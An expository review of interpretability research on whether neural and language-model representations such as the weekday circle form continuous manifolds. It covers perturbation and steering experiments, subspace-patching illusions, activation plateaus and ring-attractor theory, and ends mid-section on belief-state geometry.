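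### Perturbing a brain on and off its manifold

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, define the intrinsic manifold as the set of activity patterns that a group of neurons produces during a task. An on-manifold perturbation moves the activity to another pattern in the set, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it to a pattern outside the set. They compare this to studying a clock by moving the atoms of a cogwheel. Moving the atoms at random destroys the wheel, but moving them all together turns it and shows what it drives. Their definition doesn't require the set to be continuous or to have a particular topology, so seven separate clusters would also count as a manifold.

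Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, used both kinds of perturbation in mice. Earlier recordings from a part of the hypothalamus involved in aggression had suggested a line attractor, a continuous attractor whose stable states form a line. Position along the line seemed to track the intensity of an aggressive state. The mice had to keep their heads still, so they watched other mice fight instead of fighting themselves. From the neurons' activity, Vinograd and colleagues identified a slow dimension along the line and a fast dimension at right angles to it. They then removed the other mice and used light to stimulate five neurons at a time, choosing those that contributed most to one of the two dimensions.

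Each pulse of light lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. When the pulses targeted neurons in the slow dimension, activity settled further along the line after each one, until the effect levelled off after the third. When they targeted neurons in the fast dimension, activity left the line and then returned close to its starting point. In the most informative trials, the experimenters moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off, and it returned to its new position. If the system had only a single resting state, the activity would have returned to its original position. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons neither moved activity along the line nor pushed it off.

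*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a similar return in female mice. Brief inhibition pushed activity off a line attractor, and it then returned to the nearest stable point. A model fitted only to unperturbed activity predicted its path. These tests, like the one in which a laser moved the bump in the fly's compass, are convincing because the experimenters stopped intervening and observed how the activity changed on its own.

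The stimulation in Vinograd and colleagues' experiment produced no overt change in the mice's behaviour. The experiment is strong evidence about the circuit's dynamics, but it does not show how the rest of the brain uses a position on the line. Experiments on language models measure the output directly, so they are better suited to testing how the rest of a system uses such a position.

A perturbation can also be on-manifold in one respect and off-manifold in another. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that if an experimenter moves some neurons to a natural pattern, the other neurons do not change to match, so the brain as a whole is in an unnatural state. Cruder stimulation may not produce a natural pattern even locally. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, researchers stimulated about a cubic millimetre of a brain area involved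 in recognising objects and constructed images that matched the resulting changes in perception. A scoring algorithm classed 3 of 20 images as natural. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* adds that neural activity moves along a manifold in particular directions, so a perturbation could stay on the manifold and still go against the circuit's usual dynamics.

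Similar problems arise in language models. An experimenter usually changes one token position at one layer, while the activations at other positions still reflect the original prompt.

### Writing a new day into the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with a search that did not specify weekdays. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, using sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then gave each group two scores based on their definition of an irreducible feature. The first measured how much information the two coordinates of a plane share, under the rotation that minimizes it. The second measured how often the points fall in a narrow band around zero, as they would if the plane held two features that never occur together. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday group ranked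 9th, the group for years of the twentieth century 15th and the month group 28th. The first principal component of these groups usually tracked the feature's intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone than a circle. This fits Chris Olah's picture of a manifold whose points define rays.

Engels and colleagues then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the weekday and month circles but answered only 8 and 10, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

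To test whether the other two models use the day's position on the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the weekday token. They reduced the activations there to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map day number α, counting from 0 to 6, to the point

c(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

They then moved the activation to the ideal point for a different day, α′, and set everything outside the probe's plane to its average over all the prompts. In simplified notation, the new activation is

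x′ = x̄ + Q(c(α′) − c̄)

where x̄ is the average activation, c̄ is its position in the plane, and Q converts a movement in the plane into a movement in activation space. Averaging the rest matters because the original day may also be stored elsewhere in the activation, and a later layer could read it from there.

Testing each of the other days on every question gave 294 weekday trials, and the same procedure gave 1,584 month trials. Engels and colleagues measured the difference between the model's scores, called logits, for the original answer and the new day's answer. In early layers, setting the position in the plane had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the new day. The effect disappeared at about layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

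The probe came from the same kind of prompts as the test, so Engels and colleagues also tried the plane they had found with the sparse autoencoder. At layer 8 of Mistral, this plane shifted the average logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe. A more negative number means a stronger switch to the new answer. When they used both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, with a difference of −2.32, but the probe's plane had almost no effect (0.029).

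These experiments are good evidence that the coordinates causally affect the model's answers. Two coordinates are enough to specify which day the question is about, and a plane found by a separate method works nearly as well.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Replacing part of an activation in this way is called subspace patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can change the output as if it had changed a feature, even when the model does not normally use that subspace to represent the feature. The patch can instead activate what they call a dormant parallel pathway.

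For example, suppose a network has three hidden units, which take the values a = x, b = 0 and c = x for an input x, and its output is 2b + c. The output always equals x, and it comes entirely from c. Unit a also equals x but has no effect on the output. Changing b would change the output, but b is zero for every input.

The network's state is (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Patching the average of a and b from the second state into the first raises that average from 0.5 to 2.5. The patch changes a and b equally, so it adds 2 to each, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But patching a alone or b alone leaves the output unchanged, and patching c alone gives 5. The combined patch works only because it sets b to 2, which no real input does. This off-manifold state could mislead a researcher into concluding that the network stores x in the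 average of a and b.

Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace patching needs additional evidence that the model really uses the subspace, not that the method is unfit for interpretability. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way the subspaces were trained and evaluated. The three-unit example shows that a successful patch can be misleading, though the two sides disagree about how often this happens.

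Satchel Grant and colleagues later found, in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, for example when later weights remove the difference, but others activate hidden pathways, as in the three-unit network.

Engels and colleagues' method offers some protection against this. They confined the probe to the five components along which natural activations varied most, which would exclude a unit that never varies, like b. One of the five components could still vary with something other than the day and affect the answer through a route the model does not normally use. The result with the autoencoder's plane makes this less likely, because that plane did not come from fitting a probe to the arithmetic prompts.

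Curved subspaces raise a related problem because they can fit more patterns than flat ones. Sutter and colleagues' *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that researchers can find apparent causal matches that mean nothing if they allow arbitrarily complex maps between activations and variables. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues respond that fitting the manifold to naturally occurring activations helps rule out such matches. This constrains the manifold where natural activations exist, but only weakly in the gaps between them.

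### Steering a model's estimate of a distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied quantities that can take many more values than the seven days of the week. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and examined its predictions for the next number. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so they could compare its next-token probabilities directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched well. The researchers call the model's implicit estimate of the mean and standard deviation its belief.

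They recorded activations for means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500. Each set of activations traced a curve, and the two curves were at right angles.

They then tried to raise the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the standard deviation. Linear steering added half the difference between two average activations:

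x′ = x + ½(x̄₇₀₀ − x̄₃₀₀)

This moved the mean in the right direction, but the predictions had become much more spread out by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along a spline through the averages also moved the mean, but kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

The extra spread under linear steering reflects how this model turns activations into predictions, and does not follow from the curvature alone. If both predictions were exact normal curves and the halfway activation averaged their log probabilities, the result would be a normal curve centred on 500 with a standard deviation of 100. If it averaged their probabilities instead, the result would have two peaks and a standard deviation of about 224.

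The spline's success at 500 is less informative than it looks, because 500 is one of the means the researchers used to fit it. Steering to that point inserts a typical activation for a mean of 500, which tests causal content. A mean of 525 would be a better test, because the spline has to predict the activation there. Researchers could check that prediction against the activations for ordinary lists with a mean of 525.

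Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise each mean. The probes' accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. Steering along a smooth path through the probe directions also kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

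An independent reproduction in 2026 confirmed the steering results, including the extra spread under linear steering. However, the similarity between estimated and trained probes was substantially lower than reported, even with the original code. A reported drop in the probes' dimensionality at the last layer also disappeared under a different training algorithm, so it was at least partly a product of the fitting method.

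Two other findings limit how far the curves describe the model. Adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation did not reproduce the activations when both differed from their reference values, so the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues use as a working model does not fit these two quantities. In another experiment, the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700 partway through the list. The model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, while its estimate of the standard deviation increased and took about 300 tokens to recover. Sarfati and colleagues call the starting and finishing regions attractors. But the activations moved because the input changed, so the experiment does not test whether they return after a perturbation.

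### Steering from one day to another

Wurgaft and colleagues made the most direct case that a manifold's shape affects behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They grouped the activations by the correct answer, averaged each group and drew a spline through the averages. They built a second curve from the model's output probabilities in the same way.

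If h₀ and h₁ are the centroids for the starting and finishing values, linear steering follows

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

as t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering instead follows

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where u is a position along the activation curve and s(u) is the activation at that position. The first formula blends two activations. The second blends two positions on the curve, so the path never leaves it.

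Before steering, Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the two curves. They measured the distance between two sets of output probabilities, p and q, using the Hellinger distance, |√p − √q|/√2. They then steered between pairs of values and measured how far the outputs were from the output curve at 50 points on each path. On the way from Monday to Thursday, manifold steering moved the most likely answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Linear steering tended to jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes raised the probability of unrelated words.

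Finally, they reversed the procedure. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search moved the line towards the activation curve.

| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, measuring along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, measuring activations in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
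| Total distance from the output curve, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total distance from the output curve, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Fit of the reverse search to the activation curve (R²) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Fit of a straight line to the activation curve (R²) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The two kinds of steering replaced different amounts of the activation. Linear steering replaced all of it, while manifold steering replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest from the prompt. This difference cannot explain the weekday results. The weekday task has 49 prompts, which can differ from one another in at most 48 directions, so 64 components cover all the differences. The ages task has 909 prompts, so the difference could have contributed to its results.

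Wurgaft and colleagues also studied arrangements the model could not have learned from word statistics in training. They assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk through it. The model's activations came to reflect the grid. Steering in one direction on the fitted surface changed the predicted column and left the row almost unchanged, and steering in the other direction did the reverse. This is evidence that the output follows an arrangement the model built from the prompt.

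Wurgaft and colleagues conclude from these results that the activation and output curves reflect the same underlying structure, and that good steering depends on finding the right geometry.

### Which results depend on the shape

Swapping centroids would change the model's answer even if the seven weekday states were in random order and later layers simply responded to each one separately. The table compares this case with two others: states in calendar order with nothing meaningful between them, and a continuous ring.

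| Intervention | Random order | Calendar order, nothing meaningful between days | Continuous ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap Monday's centroid for Thursday's | The model answers for Thursday | The model answers for Thursday | The model answers for Thursday |
| Rotate the activation by a seventh of a turn | The day changes, but not always to the next one | The day moves on by one | The day moves on by one |
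| Follow a fitted curve from Monday to Thursday | The day changes in whatever order the curve visits the centroids | Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday | Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday |
| Stop halfway between Monday and Tuesday | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | The model acts on a value between the two |

Rotating by one day adds little as a test of the circle because we can already predict the result. A plot of the centroids shows that a seventh of a turn takes each day approximately to the next, and the swap shows that the model acts on whichever centroid it receives. From these two facts, we can also predict the result of any other intervention that ends at a known centroid.

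The same reasoning applies to the ordered changes in manifold steering. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday because the researchers fitted it that way. If they had fitted a curve through the days in a scrambled order, the model's most likely answer would have changed in that order.

The correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it appears. If the seven activation centroids were all equally far apart, and so were the seven sets of output probabilities, a researcher could still draw closed curves through both in the same arbitrary order. Distance along each curve would depend mainly on the number of steps between two states, so distances along the two curves would agree almost perfectly, while straight-line distances would agree less well. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern. Their weekday comparison also included only 7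 observed centroids, and the other 84 points came from the fitted curves.

Their measure of natural outputs has a similar limitation. An output counts as unnatural if it is far from a curve through seven averages, all from arithmetic questions. An even split between Monday and Thursday is far from that curve, but it would be a sensible prediction for a meeting known to be on one of those two days. Linear steering also tends to raise the probability of unrelated words, which is better evidence of a problem because it does not depend on how the researchers drew the curve.

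The reverse search is more independent because it did not use the activation curve. But its target path passed through the natural outputs for the intermediate days, and an activation that produces Friday's natural output is likely to be near Friday's centroid, however the other days are arranged. Many different activations can also produce the same output for any one prompt. The R² covers only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so departures from the curve in other directions do not lower it.

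A probe that finds a circle in calendar order should still be compared with probes trained on scrambled orders. Seven values, one for each day, have six degrees of freedom if their average is zero. If all five components in Engels and colleagues' probe vary independently from day to day, they cover five of the six. A linear probe could then fit the seven centroids to a circle in random order with an average R² of 5/6, about 0.83. Repeating the patching experiment with the scrambled-order probes would show how much the calendar order contributes.

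The effect of steering also depends on the layer. At layer 28, a smooth path through activations may produce smooth changes in output only because the model has almost finished computing its answer. When Gupta and colleagues steered along a weekday curve at layer 2, the output changed in steps.

### Interventions that test the shape

To test whether a manifold's shape has a causal role, an intervention has to move away from the known centroids or change their arrangement while keeping the seven days distinguishable. The simplest control to add to manifold steering would be a path of straight segments through the same centroids. On an ideal weekday circle, the midpoint between neighbouring days is still 90% of the way from the centre to the circle, while the midpoint between days three apart is only 22% of the way out. Linear steering between distant days may therefore fail because it passes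 near the centre, where the activation resembles an average of all the days. If the segmented path worked as well as the spline, the benefit would come from visiting the intermediate days rather than from following a curve between them.

Another test would use the faster waves that Karkada and colleagues found in cyclic concepts. The slowest wave places the days around a circle in calendar order. The next wave goes round twice a week, which puts them in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Both circles give each day its own point. Researchers could encode the day in one plane at a time, using movements of the same size, and set the rest of the activation to its average. If the model answered correctly from the first plane but not the second, the calendar circle would have a special role. Engels and colleagues' experiment is close to the first half of this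 test, which uses the calendar circle.

They also moved activations to positions that natural prompts do not produce. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre, up to twice the radius of the circle, and recorded which day had the highest logit. They concluded that the model determines the day from the angle. This test goes further than swapping centroids, because the same day had the highest logit over a range of distances. But seven separate states could produce the same result. A later layer might score each day by how far the activation extends towards that day's centroid. Doubling the distance from the centre would then double every score without changing which day scores highest, so each day would score highest throughout its own wedge. Recording only the top day also hides any gradual change within a wedge. Recording the probabilities of all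 seven days at every position would be more informative.

The best opportunities to test steering along a manifold come from quantities that vary continuously in the model's normal inputs. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives out of a valley. The car can be anywhere on the slope, so real frames produce activations all along the curve that the researchers fitted. When they steered along this curve, the output frames showed the car moving smoothly uphill. When they steered in a straight line, the car appeared blurred or in an ambiguous position, then jumped to its destination.

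The correlation of 0.996 between activation and output distances adds little, because the output probabilities were calculated from the activations' distances to the average for each position. The images are much better evidence, because the network's own decoder produced them and anyone can compare them with real frames of a car halfway up the slope. An equivalent check for weekdays would need ordinary text whose activation lies between those for two days.

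## Whether the points between observed values mean anything

The continuity claim has two parts, which need separate tests. Ordinary inputs must sometimes put the activation between the points for two known values, and the rest of the model must then act as if the concept had a value between them. For the simulated car, real frames and the decoder's images supplied this evidence. For weekdays, researchers must first decide what a point between Monday and Tuesday could represent. It might represent a time, such as late Monday evening, or uncertainty about which day is correct.

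Gupta and colleagues tested both possibilities before concluding that the weekdays are closer to seven discrete states. They also looked for activation plateaus, an indirect test that does not require guessing what the intermediate points mean.

### Activation plateaus

An activation plateau is a region of activation space where small changes have little effect on later layers. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such regions by moving an activation gradually from one prompt's value to another's. They took two prompts that differed in the last word and recorded the activations A and B at that word after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt with

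A + α(B − A)

in place of A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved.

One pair of prompts described a house at the end of a street and ended in "was very" or "was in". In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the final activation hardly moved at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly moved again. For another pair, which ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at an almost constant rate. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions and similar prompts share one. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, while models with random weights showed almost none. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

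*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from a sparse autoencoder's directions lack the plateaus that surround real ones. Sensitivity at a point on a fitted curve may therefore also help to show whether the point resembles a natural activation, with low sensitivity suggesting that it does.

However, neither a smooth response nor a step shows what the intermediate points mean. The response between "mist" and "dust" was nearly linear, although no word lies halfway between them. A model could also represent temperature continuously and still give step-like answers about whether a puddle will freeze, because the correct answer changes only near 0 °C. The sharpness of the step also depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Janiak and colleagues found a gentler step when they changed activations after the seventh layer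 instead of the first. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

### Seven regions of low sensitivity

To apply the idea to weekdays, Gupta and colleagues fitted a closed spline through the seven centroids in Llama 3.1 8B. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at the answer position in layer 28, but the new experiments steered at the weekday token in layer 2. The prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." If a prompt named day s, they replaced its activation a with

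x = a + σ(u) − cₛ

where cₛ is the centroid for day s and σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve. This moves the day and leaves the rest of the activation as it was.

The new sentences do not ask for a weekday, because such a question could itself force the model to pick one of seven outputs. The seven weekday tokens have 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position in the arithmetic prompts, and 2% at the end of the new sentences.

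When the activation moved around the ring at a constant speed, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. The same unevenness appeared in the residual stream and grew from layer 3 to layer 31, so it did not arise only in the final conversion to probabilities. Steering at layer 28 produced a smoother change.

Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the layer-28 activation changes as each number in the layer-2 activation changes. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives the overall sensitivity to changes in any direction. They calculated this norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from the centre. The norm had a local minimum at each of the seven days, and these minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

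The table shows how many times more sensitive the later activation was between days than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

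The differences are largest for movement along the ring, which shows that later layers switch rapidly from one day to the next, as they do between many pairs of dissimilar words. The argument that the intermediate points are unnatural depends more on the bottom row, because a natural activation should be stable in most directions. The difference in that row is 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and almost nothing in GPT-2 XL. A modest average is not surprising, since most directions in activation space have nothing to do with weekdays, but it makes the spokes weaker evidence than the steps in the output might suggest.

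The steps could also come from the vocabulary, which has a name for each day and none for the points between them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. The overall change became much smaller, but its seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays. The day names therefore amplify the pattern but do not fully explain it.

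This control does not address the input, where the day is also one of only seven tokens. By layer 2, the model has had little chance to combine the day's name with the surrounding text. If it builds a continuous representation of time, that representation is more likely to appear in later layers.

### Time of day

Engels and colleagues tested whether the positions between weekdays mean anything at layer 30 of Mistral 7B's 32 layers. Their earlier plots had shown nothing between adjacent weekdays, so they wrote phrases that placed an event "very early" or "very late" on each day. They then projected the activations onto the plane that best separated the seven days. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that the circle of weekdays represents time as continuous, but they did not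 test whether the model used these shifts.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in Llama with sentences that gave one of 22 clock times on each of the seven days. The shifts again went in the expected direction, but the largest was 6.3°. If the ring represented the time of the week, each day would take up about 51° and midnight would be about 26° from midday, roughly four times the largest shift. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation by similar amounts.

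The first principal component of the activations mainly tracked the hour, and the second and third, which span the weekday plane, tracked the day. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the average activations for different hours lay outside that plane.

Engels and colleagues could fairly reply that although rain might move an activation as far as a late hour does, this does not explain why later hours consistently move it towards the next day. The plane therefore contains some information about time. Even a small signal can matter if later layers amplify it, but an intervention is needed to show whether they do.

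Gupta and colleagues tested this with 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the average hour the model predicted from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. Then, in layers 2 to 28, they moved the weekday token's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. On a ring that represented continuous time, the halfway point would be 12 hours away. The average predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

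They also tried a movement of the same size along the direction that separates late times from early ones, after removing the part of it that ran along the ring. This made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, while a random movement changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The prediction therefore does depend on the weekday token's activation, and the lack of an effect along the ring cannot be explained by the model taking the hour entirely from other tokens.

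So the shifts that Engels and colleagues found are real, but there is no evidence that the model uses them as times. The intervention tested only predictions of the hour, and in a different model from theirs. A late time on Monday could still affect something else, such as how soon the model predicts a story will move on to Tuesday.

### Uncertainty between days

Another possibility is that the intermediate points may represent uncertainty. In the smooth steering results, the model divided its probability between two days when steered to a point partway between them on the layer-28 curve. Gupta and colleagues tested this idea by recording the layer-28 activation at the final full stop of 6,720 prompts of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The adverbs covered five levels, from complete confidence in one day to complete confidence in the other.

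When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days that were two or three apart, the activations formed two groups, each in the direction of one of the named days. As the wording became more balanced, both groups moved inwards, and at an even split they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt committed to one day. When the wording favoured the other day instead, 76% to 95% of activations were in that day's direction. This pattern fits neither movement around the ring nor averaging of the two days' activations. For an even split between Monday and Wednesday, movement around the ring would put the activation near Tuesday's position, while averaging would put it in Tuesday's direction but only 62% of the way from the centre to an ideal ring.

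This looks like a weaker representation of one day, not a point between two. Five other sets of wording, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. However, the two groups were too close together to separate clearly for neighbouring days, the pairs for which a continuous path is most plausible. The choice of token is another limitation, because the model may not represent its uncertainty at the full stop. Gupta and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, the weekday circle shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later positions, where the day is hard to decode.

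### Weekdays in ordinary text

Both tests depend on the researchers' guesses about what an intermediate point would mean. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the weekday circle and examined the activations for the other 32,799.

The days were not neatly separated. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, while the averages for neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. At least in the plane, natural text puts activations between these averages. They might be there because they represent intermediate values, or because the preceding words move every day's activation in the same direction.

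To distinguish between these explanations, the team replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven texts that differed only in the weekday. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one, which removes any shift that all seven share. A context that meant "late in the day" should turn each activation towards the next day, and the subtraction would not remove that rotation. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven distinct clusters appeared, so context had mostly shifted the whole arrangement without rotating it.

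The result also affects any topological test. In the plane, persistent homology might find a single connected component in the raw activations and seven in the adjusted ones. Analysts would need to say whether "the weekday manifold" means the raw or the adjusted version.

This is the best evidence that ordinary text does not fill the ring, but every excerpt ends with the name of a day, so it only shows what happens when the model has just read a word like "Monday" or "Tuesday". A passage that describes the early hours after a Monday night party without naming Tuesday would be a fairer test for points between the two days.

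### How much the smooth steering results show

Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth results of Wurgaft and colleagues to the late layer, where an activation translates almost directly into scores for the next token. Earlier in the network, many layers still process the activation and can exaggerate small differences. When the team used the same arithmetic prompts but steered the weekday token at layer 2, the output changed in steps.

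The two experiments also changed different representations. Steering the weekday token gave the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering the answer position had no effect until layer 18 and succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31. The weekday token holds the day named in the question, and the later activation at the answer position holds the answer.

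Wurgaft and colleagues could therefore reply that discrete states for the question do not rule out a continuous representation of the answer. They found that the model normally puts most of its probability on one day and spreads the rest over neighbouring days. A point between two answers could meaningfully represent confidence split between them. To show this, they would need individual prompts whose activations fall along the arcs and whose output probabilities match their positions. Their curve passes through averaged activations, so it doesn't show whether such prompts exist.

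They could also object that the steps at layer 2 depend on the spline. If the model's natural path from Monday to Tuesday bends differently from the fitted curve, the high sensitivity between days would be an artifact of the curve. Gupta and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that it would be a problem for fitted manifolds too, because anyone who steers along a fitted curve relies on its path between the centroids being right.

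### Nearly continuous rings in small networks

A system with only a few preferred positions can still represent a continuous variable. The fly's compass has few groups of neurons with distinct preferred directions, so theorists expected its bump of activity to settle into a few separate stable states. Noorman and colleagues, in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, list three signs of such states. The bump should drift to the same few directions while the fly stands still, fail to follow slow turns, and move unevenly during faster ones.

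One analysis used recordings of compass neurons from ten flies walking in darkness. It compared the drift from different starting directions instead of averaging over all pauses, and found no sign that the bump gathered at 8 or 16 preferred positions. It also found no sign of the other two problems, although accuracy varied between flies and measurements on a floating ball are imperfect.

To explain how this could work, Noorman and colleagues analysed a ring of N neurons in which the connection between neurons j and k has strength

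J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

where θ is a neuron's preferred direction, J_I sets the uniform inhibition and J_E sets how strongly the connection depends on direction. Each neuron is silent below a threshold, and above it the firing rate rises in proportion to the input. While the same neurons stay active, the network behaves as a linear system, and at certain values of J_E this system has a continuous line of stable states. As the bump moves past the end of the line, one neuron falls silent at the moment another becomes active, and a new line begins. The lines join to form a closed ring.

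Four neurons are enough to form a continuous ring attractor. With six, the ring is exactly continuous when J_E is 2.4, 4 or 12, but at J_E = 3 it breaks into separate stable states 60° apart. If each neuron has a time constant of 0.1 seconds, an activity bump near one of these states drifts toward it with a time constant of 0.4 seconds. Larger networks tolerate more noise and less exact tuning.

A strong input can hide the breaks. In the model, the ratio of the bump's slowest to its fastest speed is approximately

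(v − v₀)/(v + v₀)

where v is the input velocity and v₀ is the lowest velocity that keeps the bump moving all the way round. At twice v₀ the ratio is one third, but at twenty times v₀ it is about 0.9. Smooth movement under a strong push is therefore weak evidence for a continuous set of stable states. Slow turns and pauses are better tests.

No living network could keep its connections at exactly the right strength. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, explain why it may not need to. In a simplified version of their example, two neurons inhibit each other with strength w and receive the same constant input:

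dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − wx₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − wx₁]₊

The brackets mean that negative values count as zero. When w = 1, every non-negative pair of rates that adds up to 1 is stable, so the network can store any value along a line. While both neurons receive positive input, the difference between their rates, d, follows

dd/dt = −(1 − w)d

If w falls to 0.99, the continuous attractor disappears and only the state with equal rates is stable. But the difference between the rates takes 100 units of time to shrink by 63%, whereas a push off the line fades that much in about half a unit. If one unit is 0.1 seconds, the network corrects the push in about 0.05 seconds and retains its memory for roughly 10 seconds. An animal that needed the memory for only a second or two would lose little of it.

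Ságodi and colleagues use a general theorem to show that this is typical. If a continuous attractor pulls in nearby states strongly enough, a small enough change to it leaves a slow manifold that has the same topology and still attracts those states. The average memory error after time t is at most t times the fastest drift speed on the manifold. When they randomly altered the six-neuron compass model, the ring of stable states broke into between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, some stable and some unstable, but all lay on an intact ring.

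They also trained recurrent networks to remember or update an angle. The most common solution was again a ring of alternating stable and unstable points. Networks that were equally accurate over the time spans used in training could differ greatly in accuracy over longer ones, because the eventual error depends on how far apart the stable points are.

A system with a few separate stable states can therefore still store the values between them for as long as it needs to. By the same reasoning, seven sensitivity minima would not settle the weekday question even if they were much deeper. The stronger evidence against continuity is that researchers have not found inputs that produce values between days that the model then uses.

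### Concepts with values in between

Belief states are a better candidate for continuity, because a good predictor needs the intermediate values. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources with hidden states. One source had three hidden states and produced the letters A, B and C. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the current state can only assign a probability to each possibility. If η is the row of probabilities before the next letter x arrives, the updated probabilities are

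η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and each new letter moves the point.

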